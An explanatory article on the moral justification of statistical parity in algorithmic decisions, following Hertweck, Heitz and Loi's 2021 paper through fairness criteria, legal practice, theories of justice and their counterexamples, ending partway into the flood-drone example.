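# Hertweck, Heitz and Loi on when statistical parity is morally required

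## What is statistical parity, and why does it need a moral reason?

Statistical parity requires a system that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, to give positive decisions to every social group at the same rate. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, asked when a system morally ought to meet this requirement. The most plausible general rule they could find was that parity is morally required exactly when the groups start life with equal potential and injustice or faulty measurement explains the later differences between them. They then rejected this rule with two counterexamples and concluded that knowing whether the differences between groups are just does not settle whether to enforce parity.

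Corinna Hertweck and Christoph Heitz worked at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW). Michele Loi worked at the University of Zurich, where Hertweck was also affiliated. The three presented the paper in March 2021 at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded the work through its research programme on digital transformation (grant 187473). Heitz led the project, which had a budget of 619,808 Swiss francs according to ZHAW's *Socially acceptable AI and fairness trade-offs in predictive analytics*.

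### Three criteria and a loan example

The two main alternatives to statistical parity are separation and sufficiency. The 2026 survey *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* still lists all three among the most relevant group fairness criteria. To define them, let A be a person's group, Y the true outcome (1 if the person would repay a loan, 0 if not) and D the decision or prediction (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal). A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom Y = 1, written P(Y = 1 | A = a).

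- Statistical parity: each group receives positive decisions at the same rate, so P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b). Hertweck and her co-authors use the name "independence", and others write "demographic parity".
- Separation: among people with the same true outcome, each group receives positive decisions at the same rate, so P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for y = 0 and y = 1. Another common name is "equalized odds".
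- Sufficiency: among people with the same prediction, the true outcome is equally common in each group, so P(Y = 1 | D = d, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, A = b) for d = 0 and d = 1.

Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and 60 people in the first group would repay but only 30 in the second. A bank with a perfect predictor lends to exactly those 90 people. It meets separation because, in both groups, everyone who would repay gets a loan and everyone who would default is refused. It also meets sufficiency because, in both groups, everyone it accepts repays and everyone it refuses would have defaulted. But it violates statistical parity because it accepts 60% of the first group and 30% of the second.

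Now suppose the bank must satisfy parity and accepts the best 45 applicants from each group. In the first group, it has to refuse 15 people who would have repaid. In the second, only 30 people would repay, so it also lends to 15 who will default. The table gives the resulting rates. The true positive rate is the share of good payers who get a loan, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters who get one. The last two rows show the average rates if the bank instead draws 45 names from each group by lot.

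| Policy | Group | Accepted | True positive rate | False positive rate | Repayment among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | First | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Perfect predictor | Second | 30 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Best 45 from each | First | 45 | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Best 45 from each | Second | 45 | 100% | 21% | 67% |
| Lottery | First | 45 | 45% | 45% | 60% |
| Lottery | Second | 45 | 45% | 45% | 30% |

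### Why the criteria conflict

A cleverer bank could not have avoided this. Suppose some system meets both parity and sufficiency. A group's base rate is an average of two repayment rates, one among the people accepted and one among the people refused, weighted by the share of the group in each pile:

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) · P(D = 1 | A = a) + P(Y = 1 | D = 0, A = a) · P(D = 0 | A = a)

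Sufficiency makes the first factor in each product the same for every group, and parity does the same for the second factor. The right-hand side is then equal across groups, so the base rates on the left must be equal too. If the base rates are 60% and 30%, no system can satisfy both sufficiency and parity.

Parity and separation leave one more way out. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, derive it as follows. Under separation the two groups share one true positive rate (TPR) and one false positive rate (FPR). If p is a group's base rate, its acceptance rate is p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR. Setting the acceptance rates of groups a and b equal and rearranging gives

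(p_a − p_b) · (TPR − FPR) = 0

Parity and separation can both hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. In the second case, someone who would repay a loan is no more likely to get one than someone who would default, as in the lottery in the table. So when base rates differ, only a system whose decisions are unrelated to repayment can satisfy both.

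Bargh and colleagues also consider parity without a lottery, using an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications. A third of its 6,000 experienced workers repay on time, compared with a tenth of its 2,000 young workers. A classifier that passes 70% of those who repay on time and 30% of those who don't, in both groups, passes 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. If the bank forces both groups' overall pass rates to 30% while still passing 70% of those who repay on time, the false positive rate becomes 10% for experienced workers and 26% for young ones.

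Separation and sufficiency also conflict unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. That conflict made the subject famous. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. They found that it wrongly flagged black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, which violated a form of separation. The company behind it appealed to a form of sufficiency, replying that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. Theorists soon proved that COMPAS could not have satisfied both criteria, because its predictions were imperfect and the groups' base rates differed.

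### Getting closer to two criteria at once

All of this concerns exact satisfaction, and a bank or court might settle for less. Hertweck and Räz (2022), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, asked whether a system could at least move towards two criteria together. They measured the distance from each criterion by mutual information, written I, which is the amount that one variable reveals about another. The parity gap is I(D; A): it is zero when the decision reveals nothing about the person's group. The separation gap, I(D; A | Y), is the same quantity among people with the same true outcome, and it breaks down into

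I(D; A | Y) = I(D; A) − I(Y; D) + I(Y; D | A)

The first term on the right is the parity gap, so one might expect that shrinking it would also shrink the separation gap. The corresponding formula for sufficiency replaces the parity term with I(A; Y), the link between group and true outcome, which changing the predictor cannot alter.

To test this, Hertweck and Räz trained logistic regression models, which are simple and interpretable predictors, on three standard datasets: 1,000 German credit records, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and 6,167 US rearrest records and 30,162 income records, both with race. During training they penalised one gap at a time (parity, separation or sufficiency), raised the penalty's weight from 0 to 100, and measured all three gaps with five-fold cross-validation. Penalising either the parity gap or the separation gap also narrowed the other. Penalising separation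 or sufficiency mostly didn't improve the other, except on the German data, where a sufficiency penalty seemed to improve separation.

How encouraging this is depends on how the two gaps closed. A lottery has no parity gap and no separation gap, so a model can move closer to both criteria just by becoming less informative. The accuracy results are at least partly consistent with this, since the parity and separation penalties lowered accuracy by comparable amounts. Hertweck and Räz also leave open what a partly closed gap means morally.

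Joachim Baumann's thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a platform that acts on people's predicted probability of clicking. When two groups have the same distribution of click probabilities, satisfying any one fairness criterion also satisfies the others. When their base rates differ, enforcing statistical parity greatly reduces predictive parity, the part of sufficiency that concerns people with a positive prediction.

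None of these results gives a reason to prefer one criterion to another. They take the base rates as given, and the figures 60 and 30 would be the same whether the gap came from discrimination or from people's free choices. The 15 good payers whom the bank turns down in order to achieve parity have a complaint. The second group may have one too, if so few of its members can repay because of an earlier wrong. Weighing these complaints requires a view about what people owe one another. Hertweck and colleagues therefore hold that no purely mathematical or technical argument can settle when to choose parity over other criteria. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, similarly calls for a substantive theory of justice to guide the choice.

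### Parity in law and official practice

Regulators and employers already use statistical parity without such a theory. In 1978 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other agencies issued hiring guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, which is parity with some leeway. If an employer hires from one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for another, it may be liable for disparate impact, meaning harm that falls disproportionately on one group, even if nobody intended it. The perfect predictor in the loan example approves 60% of the first group and 30% of the second, a ratio of 0.5, so it would fail if the rule applied to lending. To pass while still accepting only good payers, the bank would have to cut its loans to the first group from 60 to 37.

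An employer can defend a practice that fails the four-fifths test by showing that the job requires it, so the test is only a rule of thumb. But Hertweck and colleagues cite research showing that vendors of hiring algorithms treat it as a strict constraint.

The guidelines are now being challenged, partly on moral grounds. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger's (2026) Courthouse News report, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, the office called the commission's approach a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate" that pushes employers into decisions based on race. The commission plans to rescind the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Other agencies could still apply them.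 Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal the Civil Rights Act. Its own disparate impact provisions cover AI hiring tools, as Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*.

Statistical parity is better established in the Netherlands. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre but write in their own names, describe a 2025 framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights for judging risk profiling. When an authority uses a profile to pick people for closer investigation, the framework calls for comparing each group's share of those picked with its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues prove that requiring the two shares to be equal is the same as requiring statistical parity. They find the same test in an investigation of Dutch student grants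 and in a study of minorities in the criminal justice system.

Statistical parity is attractive in practice because an auditor can check it from the decisions alone, whereas separation and sufficiency require the true outcomes, which are often missing. Recorded outcomes may also be unreliable. Whether someone repaid a loan is a fairly hard fact, but a past hiring decision may itself have been discriminatory. Bargh and colleagues still want auditors to look for unequal base rates before relying on a parity result, because a system that passes the test may make more mistakes about one group than another, and one that fails may have equal error rates.

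### The case against parity, and a reply

Computer scientists were already sceptical of parity in 2011, when *Fairness Through Awareness*, by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, gave three examples in which a system meets parity and still treats individuals badly. In one, the most talented members of a minority go into engineering while the most talented members of the majority go into finance. An employer who recruits only from finance can hire both groups at equal rates and still miss the best minority candidates. In another, an advertiser shows an advert to both groups equally often, but picks likely customers in one group and unlikely ones in the other.

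The worst case is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a hostile bank gives all 45 of its loans in the second group to people who will default. The bank meets parity and can later cite the defaults as grounds for refusing that group altogether.

Moritz Hardt, one of the co-authors, returned to the subject in 2016 with Eric Price and Nathan Srebro. They objected that a perfect predictor always meets separation but breaks parity wherever base rates differ, so requiring parity sometimes rules out a system that makes no mistakes. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) lists two similar standard objections, that parity is not meritocratic and that it reduces efficiency. In the loan example, the 15 good payers who were refused illustrate the first objection, and the 15 defaults illustrate the second.

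Räz (2021) re-examined the arguments of 2011 and 2016 in *Group Fairness*, a paper for the same conference as Hertweck, Heitz and Loi's. He judged the case against parity "rather weak" and argued that parity has a distinctive role in thinking about fairness.

He seems right about the first set of objections. Dwork's examples show that parity is not enough for fairness, but fairness may still sometimes require parity along with something else, such as choosing the best-qualified people within each group. Dwork and colleagues themselves designed a method, which they called "fair affirmative action", that imposes parity between groups while treating similar people within each group alike.

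The objection from accuracy is harder to dismiss, because the 15 good payers do lose their loans. But real predictors are imperfect, and Räz showed that making an imperfect predictor more accurate does not always bring it closer to separation or sufficiency. Even a perfect predictor reproduces any existing gap between the groups. If the second group's base rate is 30% because of past discrimination, a bank that makes no mistakes will lend to that group half as often as to the first for as long as the effects of the discrimination last.

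## How does the rule that parity corrects injustice arise?

A gap between two groups' acceptance rates can come from the applicants' abilities, the records that measure them, or the decision itself. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separated these stages so that computer scientists would have to state their assumptions about each. Hertweck and colleagues derived a rule for statistical parity from that framework, found that its only justification was mathematical, and reformulated it as a moral rule about injustice.

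### Three spaces and two views of the data

The construct space holds the characteristics a decision-maker would like to base the decision on. A college might want students with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal, but nobody can observe it directly. The observed space holds what the college can measure instead, such as a score from a survey about grit. The decision space holds the resulting predictions or decisions. Each space has a measure of distance between people. Two applicants are close in the construct space if they are similarly suited to college, and close in the decision space if they get similar decisions.

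Nobody can see the construct space, so any claim about it is an assumption. On the view that "what you see is what you get", measurement preserves the distances between people up to a small error, so test scores and school grades reflect true ability well enough. On the opposing view, measurement distorts distances between groups more than distances within them. Friedler and colleagues call this structural bias, and Hertweck and colleagues call it measurement bias. For example, research found that verbal questions in the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African American students.

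People who suspect measurement bias often add the axiom that "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have nearly the same distribution of abilities in the construct space, though individuals still differ. The axiom doesn't follow from measurement bias, because one group could really be better at a task while a biased test exaggerates its lead.

Friedler and colleagues then give two everyday words technical meanings:

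- Fairness: people who are close in the construct space are also close in the decision space. For a decision procedure f and two small thresholds ε and ε′, if d(x, y) ≤ ε then d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ε′.
- Non-discrimination: the path from the construct space to the decision space distorts the distances between groups little compared with the distances within them. The ratio of the two distortions, which they call group skew, must stay below a chosen limit.

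A system can fail at non-discrimination by widening a gap or by closing a real one.

### A rule for parity, and whether Friedler's theorem supports it

In Proposition 3.3, Hertweck and colleagues extract the rule that one should enforce statistical parity if and only if there is measurement bias and the groups have equal abilities.

They get the "if" half of the rule from Friedler's claim that, under measurement bias, only a system that equalises the groups' outcomes can achieve non-discrimination. Such a system can still fail, because if one group is better at the task, equalising outcomes gives its members worse decisions than less able people in the other group. So the rule must also require that the groups have equal abilities. The "only if" half comes from two other remarks. Friedler and colleagues call equal outcomes "unfair" when what you see is what you get, and they think that anyone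 who tries to eliminate the gap is assuming that the groups are equal.

Friedler's own theorem (4.3) assumes less than this. Suppose the groups lie within ε of one another in the construct space, and the system keeps them within ε′ of one another in the decision space. Then no distance between groups can change by more than the larger of ε and ε′. The distortion within groups is at least a small δ, because Friedler and colleagues add a little noise to avoid dividing by zero. Group skew is therefore at most max(ε, ε′)/δ. The proof assumes nothing about measurement, so if the groups have equal abilities, parity guarantees non-discrimination even when the measurements are biased.

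Measurement bias matters for a more practical reason, which is that it affects whether anyone has to enforce parity. If abilities are equal and the measurements are accurate, the groups look alike in the data, and a system that treats identical records identically will select them at about the same rate without enforcement. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, proved a version of this: when groups have equal abilities, every model that predicts the construct perfectly satisfies parity. If the records are biased, a model trained on them tends to reproduce the bias, and someone has to remove the gap. Proposition 3.3 therefore makes most sense as a rule about when to enforce parity. It would be wrong as a rule about when parity is a good outcome, since equal outcomes harm nobody when the groups are equal and the data are accurate.

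Yeom and Tschantz also calculated how much parity limits accuracy when abilities differ. If d is the gap between the groups' true base rates, a system that meets parity can be right about at most 1 − d/2 of people, averaged over the two groups. In the loan example, the base rates are 60% and 30%, so the maximum is 85%. The bank that lent to the best 45 applicants in each group reached that maximum, with 15 errors per hundred people in each group.

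### Adding potential and life's bias

"We're all equal" is ambiguous about when the groups are equal. Friedler and colleagues allow that a college might care about applicants' abilities on the day they apply, or about their potential at birth. They also allow a reading in which the groups differ, but the college should treat them as equal because the differences come from things like the quality of local schools. They combine these readings into one axiom because the mathematics is the same for each.

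Hertweck and colleagues argue that judging a gap morally requires knowing at which stage it arose. They therefore add a potential space, which represents what people could become. They take the idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished people's "native endowments" from the abilities they later develop. Potential is fixed at birth or, strictly, at conception, because social conditions already affect a fetus. The table applies the four spaces to their example of a company hiring salespeople.

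| Space | What it holds in the hiring example | What can open a gap on the way to the next space |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | Innate traits, such as extroversion, that could make someone good at sales | Life's bias, such as unequal schools, money and connections |
| Construct | How well each candidate can sell now | Measurement bias, such as a test that understates one group's skill |
| Observed | CV, motivation letter and interview impressions | Direct discrimination, such as treating equal CVs differently |
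| Decision | Predicted performance and the hiring decision | |

*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) builds on both frameworks, and later work adds a utility space for the benefit or harm a decision brings.

"We're all equal" combines two assumptions, equal potential and equal abilities, and a person can hold either, both or neither. Suppose two groups have the same average potential for sales, but one has less money, so its members more often take odd jobs instead of unpaid internships. By the time they apply for sales jobs, they are worse at selling, and their CVs reflect this accurately. The groups have equal potential but unequal abilities, and there is no measurement bias.

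Under Proposition 3.3 the company shouldn't enforce parity here. Doing so would also violate Friedler's "fairness", because it would treat candidates of similar present ability differently. Hertweck and colleagues accept that this is consistent. They object that if injustice has shaped people's abilities, similar ability is a poor standard for what people are owed. Friedler's definition of "fairness" assumes that standard without a moral argument for it.

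### The argument from responsibility

Hertweck and colleagues look for a moral argument in a case from Binns's *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019). According to a bank's records, women have repaid loans less often than men. Clerks may have been more lenient with men's deadlines, so that a man and a woman who paid equally late ended up with different records. Women may also be single parents more often, with expenses that are hard to predict, and so may really have had more trouble repaying. In the framework's terms, the clerks' leniency is a case of measurement bias, and the burdens of single parenthood are a case of life's bias.

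Binns thinks that parity may be appropriate if the bank concludes that unjust social structures explain the gap. If people's own choices explain it, he suggests equal calibration, a relative of sufficiency that lets acceptance rates differ when repayment rates do. Hertweck and colleagues look for a principle that would make both of his explanations morally relevant, and they find it in responsibility. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

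1. It is unfair for people to bear costs because of factors for which they are not responsible.
2. A woman is not responsible for the clerks' leniency towards men, so it is unfair if the resulting record costs her a loan.
3. Nor are people responsible for the circumstances in which they were born and grew up.
4. So it is also unfair if the effects of those circumstances cost them a loan.

This leads to Proposition 4.1, that parity should be enforced if and only if the groups have equal potential and there is either measurement bias or life's bias.

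The analogy between the two biases is imperfect. Hertweck and colleagues note that measurement bias is open to a further complaint, based on merit. If two people contribute equally and a biased measure favours one of them, the other loses a benefit that both deserved equally. A person whom life's bias has made less able doesn't have that complaint. Correcting a biased record also brings the bank's decisions closer to people's real ability to repay, whereas correcting for life's bias moves them further away and places part of the burden on good payers in the other group, who may not be responsible for the injustice either.

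It's also unclear why the remedy should be parity. Binns thinks a bank worried about injustice could instead adjust the records of individual women. He compares this to a college treating a disadvantaged applicant's SAT score of 1500 as equivalent to someone else's 1600. He adds that the same worry could justify equal error rates. The responsibility argument gives a reason to correct for a disadvantage, but it would take a further argument to show that equal acceptance rates are the right correction.

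### Which life's bias is unjust?

Proposition 4.1 is too broad, because people's abilities also reflect their choices, and they are responsible for at least some of those. Hertweck and colleagues therefore restrict the rule to unjust life's bias. Applying this restriction requires a theory of justice, and they compare two.

Luck egalitarians hold that an inequality is unjust if the people it affects are not responsible for it and suitable institutions could have prevented or redressed it. On this view, being born with less talent is as much a matter of luck as being born poor. Rawls is more permissive, accepting inequalities that reflect people's native endowments and motivations if the social class they were born into does not influence the outcome and institutions do as much as possible for the least advantaged. The first condition is the core of what he calls fair equality of opportunity.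 A gifted salesperson may then earn more than others, as long as the poorest gain from the extra productivity.

The gap that unpaid internships produce is unjust under both theories. Their dispute over natural talent matters less here because the rule is already based on the assumption that the groups have equal potential, so talent can't explain a gap between them. The theories can still differ on what happens after birth. Suppose that children in one community grow up with less interest in sales careers. Rawls could accept the resulting gap if his conditions hold, whereas a luck egalitarian would probably point out that the children didn't choose their upbringing. The line between choice and luck is also disputed. Binns reports that, according to some critics, even free choices, such as giving up a lucrative career to help others, shouldn't leave people much worse off.

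This raises a problem for the idea of just life's bias between groups. One person may freely choose to work less hard than another. But if two large groups have equal potential and the members of one make a certain choice much more often, something must have caused the pattern, and the individuals are presumably not responsible for that cause. Hertweck and colleagues reply with two cases.

The first concerns bedtime stories. The philosopher Andrew Mason holds that parents who read to their children never create an unjust inequality, even if the children score higher on intelligence tests as a result. If parents in some cultures read to their children more than parents in others, his view implies that the resulting gap between the groups is just. Luck egalitarians would have to disagree, because children don't choose their parents.

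The other case is a genetic disease that is more common in one population because its members descend from a few founders. Extra screening and treatment for that population are a form of life's bias, since they give it more resources than other groups. But they offset a disadvantage that nobody is responsible for, so a luck egalitarian would call them just.

The disease case shows that "life's bias" is a neutral term that can cover help as well as harm. It gives the rule little support, though, because the populations have unequal potential, so the rule would not apply to them anyway. The restriction matters only in the bedtime stories case, and only for people who reject luck egalitarianism. A strict luck egalitarian who also assumes equal potential would find few, if any, cases in which life's bias between groups is just.

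This restriction yields Proposition 4.2, the injustice rule, which requires parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and there is either measurement bias or unjust life's bias. The table shows whether each version requires parity.

| Cause of the gap | Proposition 3.3 | Proposition 4.1 | Injustice rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biased test (equal potential and equal abilities) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
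| Unaffordable internships (equal potential) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bedtime stories, on Mason's view (equal potential) | No | Yes | No |
| Unequal potential alone | No | No | No |

### When only part of a gap is unjust

Real gaps usually have several causes. Hertweck and colleagues don't discuss how the rule applies to such gaps, so the example and the criticism below are not theirs. Suppose that 60% of candidates in one group and 30% in the other are qualified for a sales job, although the groups have equal potential. Unaffordable internships account for 10 percentage points of the gap. The other 20 come from a cause that everyone accepts as just.

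Some of the life's bias here is unjust, so the injustice rule requires full parity. But without the injustice, 40% of the second group would be qualified, and the gap would still be 20 points. Hiring at equal rates would also remove this remaining gap, which nobody thinks is unjust. The rule would still require full parity if the internships accounted for only one point of the 30, but it would require no correction if they accounted for none.

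The problem arose when equal potential replaced equal abilities. Under Proposition 3.3 the groups were equally able, so any observed gap had to be entirely an error. Equal potential does not guarantee this, because a just difference in ability may have developed since birth.

One could read the rule more strictly, so that it applies only when injustice or faulty measurement explains the entire gap. The company would then have no duty to enforce parity in the mixed case, but the rule would also provide no partial remedy for the 10 unjust points. Hertweck and colleagues allow a decision-maker to enforce parity partially, but as a compromise with other goals, such as profit or saving lives.

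Yeom and Tschantz propose a limit that could be adapted to this. They allow a model's decisions to differ between groups by at most α times the observed gap, where α is the share of that gap explained by real differences in the construct. When α is 0, the limit requires statistical parity. Their α concerns accuracy rather than justice, but if it stood for the just share of the gap, the company in the example would have an α of two-thirds and could hire at rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

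α is hard to estimate. Binns writes that it is hard, both empirically and politically, to agree on how far luck and choice explain a gap. He suggests that in some settings the most workable assumption may be that disadvantage explains all of it. This is a decent practical defence of full parity when nobody can estimate the shares, but not when the company knows that most of the gap is just.

### Can the rule rest on a contested theory of justice?

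Whether the injustice rule applies often depends on which theory of justice one accepts. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, argue that public judgements of algorithmic bias shouldn't depend on that choice. They say that a regulator, ethics committee or activist who calls an algorithm biased is demanding that someone fix it, and that this demand is authoritarian if the other side could reasonably reject it. They count a disagreement as reasonable only if it would persist when both sides reasoned flawlessly, had equally good evidence and were adequately motivated by morality. They think disputes over egalitarianism meet this standard.

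Their main example resembles the cases that motivate the injustice rule. A bank lends less often to members of an ethnic minority, but the disparity disappears once one controls for income, assets, education and credit history. The minority does worse on these measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. If the groups have equal potential, the injustice rule requires parity. Muralidharan and colleagues would let a regulator call the bank's algorithm biased only if it is less accurate for the minority, its use violates even the most permissive reasonable theory of justice, and nobody could reasonably deny that the bank is shirking a responsibility. If the algorithm's predictions are equally accurate for both groups, the first condition is not met.

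*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* uses a medical example to show how far the theories differ. Human graders detect 90% of serious cases of a diabetic eye disease. An algorithm detects 97% in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. Egalitarians consider the new inequality bad in at least one respect. People who hold that justice requires only a decent minimum for everyone may see nothing wrong, since both groups are better off than before. If the algorithm detected only 89% in the first group, below the existing standard of care, using it on that group would be wrong under all the theories.

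Hertweck and colleagues didn't address this objection, which came four years after their paper, but their position allows several replies. Muralidharan and colleagues exempt scholarly debate and a chief executive who decides that her own company's algorithm is too biased to use. A bank that adopts the injustice rule for itself would seem to be exempt too, but a regulator that imposes the rule on every bank would not.

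People can also agree that life's bias exists without agreeing on whether it is unjust, because the term only describes how potential turns into ability. The framework thus narrows the dispute to one openly moral question, and in many real cases the theories give the same answer to it. Hertweck and colleagues think present-day US society is very unjust according to both luck egalitarianism and Rawls. Both theories are fairly egalitarian, so their agreement wouldn't satisfy a libertarian. But Muralidharan and colleagues themselves argue that libertarians should object to inequalities that trace back to slavery and to legal restrictions on black Americans, which widens the agreement on some of the most important cases.

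Declining to correct a gap isn't neutral either. A bank that chooses equal calibration treats the gap in repayment as acceptable, and as Binns says, nobody can choose a fairness criterion without some contestable assumptions. Binns (2017) had earlier argued in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* that organisations should justify their automated decisions by the democratic ideal of public reason, a standard much like the one behind the objection. Benton, in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, answers that a society's shared moral assumptions may themselves need an audit.

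The hardest part of the objection to answer is about who has to act. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that many acts contribute to an unjust pattern without being wrong, such as selling a house at a price that other people's racism has distorted. Two people could agree that the minority's low repayment rate is unjust and still disagree about whether it should be corrected by the bank or by the government, through schools and taxes. The responsibility argument is a reason why the applicants shouldn't bear the burden of the injustice, but it doesn't establish that the bank should.

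## Do the two counterexamples defeat the rule?

An "if and only if" rule fails if either half of it fails. The first half of the injustice rule is that a decision-maker must enforce parity whenever the groups have equal potential and either unjust life's bias or measurement bias is present. The second half is that a decision-maker doesn't have to enforce it otherwise. Hertweck and colleagues give one counterexample to each half.

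Both examples leave out measurement bias. When records are accurate, the injustice rule reduces to enforcing parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and life's bias is unjust. An example with accurate records that refutes this simpler rule therefore refutes the full one. An example against the second half would prove nothing if it involved faulty measurement, because that is already a ground for parity under the injustice rule.

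### A disease that injustice makes more common

The first example is about a severe congenital disorder that has no mild form and causes great pain and an early death. Every child has the same innate risk, so the two groups, "green" and "orange", have equal potential. But the risk rises if the mother breathes certain pollutants during pregnancy, and mothers in the green group more often live near chemical factories because discrimination keeps them out of better jobs and they can't afford to move. Hertweck and colleagues made the injustice this blatant so that even moderate egalitarians would recognise it.

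An expensive therapy cures the disorder, but only before birth, and it causes migraines about once a month. The therapy is worth it for someone who would otherwise have the disorder, but it only harms anyone else. A model can predict perfectly from a harmless examination which fetuses will develop the disorder, and the hospital treats exactly those. It therefore treats green patients more often than orange ones, which violates parity, so under the injustice rule it ought to change its decisions.

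Hertweck and colleagues give no figures, but suppose the disorder would affect 20 of every 1,000 green children and 5 of every 1,000 orange ones. The hospital could reach parity by treating 20 per 1,000 in both groups, which means giving the therapy to 15 healthy orange children. Or it could treat 5 per 1,000 in both groups and leave 15 sick green children without a cure. At a rate in between, it would make both kinds of mistake. At 12 per 1,000, for example, it would miss 8 sick green children and treat 7 healthy orange ones, again making 15 mistakes in total.

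### Why nobody has a claim against the accurate decision

Hertweck and colleagues go further than the familiar complaint that parity rules out a perfect predictor. They consider the decision from the position of each person it affects. A child who would have had the disorder is certain to get the cure, and a healthy child is certain to avoid the migraines. Neither has any reason to prefer another way of distributing the therapy, so neither has a claim against this one.

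They argue that nobody in this case has any claim to a different decision, not even one that other people's claims outweigh. Parity would harm at least one person, even if it required only a single wrong diagnosis, and it would benefit nobody. The person harmed would have a claim against parity and nobody would have a claim to it, so enforcing it would be wrong.

This is a contractualist argument. Contractualists who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon judge a principle by the objections that individuals could reasonably raise against it, and compare those objections one person at a time. Utilitarians add up everyone's benefits and harms and favour the largest total. They might therefore leave one sick child untreated if this spared enough other people their migraines. Rawls objected that such reasoning ignores the separateness of persons, since one person bears the loss and others get the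 gain. The perfect predictor never requires that choice, so utilitarians and contractualists can both endorse it, which is why Hertweck and colleagues consider their verdict robust.

Green families have a serious grievance about the discrimination and the pollution, but equal treatment rates would remedy neither. If the hospital equalized the rates by treating fewer green children, it would also deny the cure to victims of the injustice. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* reaches the same conclusion about a similar case, in which poor access to nutritious food causes the disease.

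An egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad in itself might still see a reason for parity. Even with the perfect predictor, 20 per 1,000 green people will have migraines from the therapy and only 5 per 1,000 orange people, and this gap goes back to an injustice. Treating 15 healthy orange children would close the gap, but only by making those children worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. Reducing inequality hardly justifies giving healthy children migraines, but the argument that nobody has a claim does assume that claims come from what is good or bad for particular people.

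### Three objections to the disease example

One objection is that the therapy is an odd thing to distribute equally, because it harms most of the people who might get it. Hertweck and colleagues reply that the same is true of many decisions in the fairness debate. A university place may harm a student who can't cope with the course. A prisoner who gets parole and reoffends may return to prison with a worse record. A borrower who defaults may end up worse off than one the bank refused.

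The reply saves the counterexample, because the injustice rule makes no exception for decisions of this kind. But it also suggests an obvious repair, which is to limit the rule to cases where a positive decision benefits everyone who receives it. The disease example would not be a counterexample to that narrower rule. If a company correctly predicts that a candidate would be a poor salesperson, the candidate may still want the job and would have some reason to prefer a different decision. Hertweck and colleagues concede that not every case with a perfect predictor is relevantly like theirs, but add that one counterexample is enough to refute a general rule.

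Another objection is that no predictor is perfect. Hertweck and colleagues answer that a moral theory should be right about hypothetical cases too, and that anyone who defends parity here has to explain what is wrong with the perfect predictor. They add that some clinical predictions are very accurate, and that people often treat them as certain.

A stronger answer is that the example doesn't need a perfect test. Suppose the test detects 90% of affected fetuses and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones, in both groups. It then flags about 28 of every 1,000 green fetuses and 14 of every 1,000 orange ones. A flagged green fetus has a 65% chance of having the disorder, and a flagged orange one has a 31% chance. The disorder is so terrible that the therapy is plausibly in the interests of both. For every 1,000 patients in each group, the hospital would have to reach parity by refusing the therapy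 to about 13 green patients who tested positive, or by giving it to about 13 orange patients who tested negative and almost certainly don't need it. Each of these patients could object that the hospital was acting against their interests on the evidence it had. Patients who got wrong results would also have a complaint, but it would be about the test, and parity wouldn't address it.

The last objection is that efficiency alone explains the verdict. The perfect predictor produces the best total outcome, so the example may be irrelevant to fairness. Hertweck and colleagues reply that if the efficient solution is also clearly the fair one in some cases, a theory of fairness should explain why. They argue that it is fair because nobody has a claim against it. Their second example tests this explanation against the simpler one, because in that case the efficient decision does leave someone with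 a claim.

So the first half of the rule fails, and it also fails for faulty measurement, which Hertweck and colleagues set aside. Suppose the hospital's old test wrongly flags 5 healthy green fetuses per 1,000 along with the 20 affected ones, while its results for orange fetuses are correct. The groups still have equal potential, so the injustice rule requires parity in this case of measurement bias. But the right response is to fix the test and treat 20 green fetuses and 5 orange ones per 1,000. Measurement bias is a good reason to correct the error, but correcting it leads to parity only if the groups really are alike.

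### Rescue drones after a flood

The second example is meant to show that parity can be a duty without any injustice. A flood hits a city and its suburbs, and an algorithm allocates rescue drones. Most orange people live in the densely populated city and most green people in the thinly populated suburbs. A drone is much more likely to find and save someone in the city. An algorithm that maximises lives saved therefore sends drones to the suburbs only after drones have saved a large share of the people in the city. An orange person might then be ten times as likely to survive as a green one.

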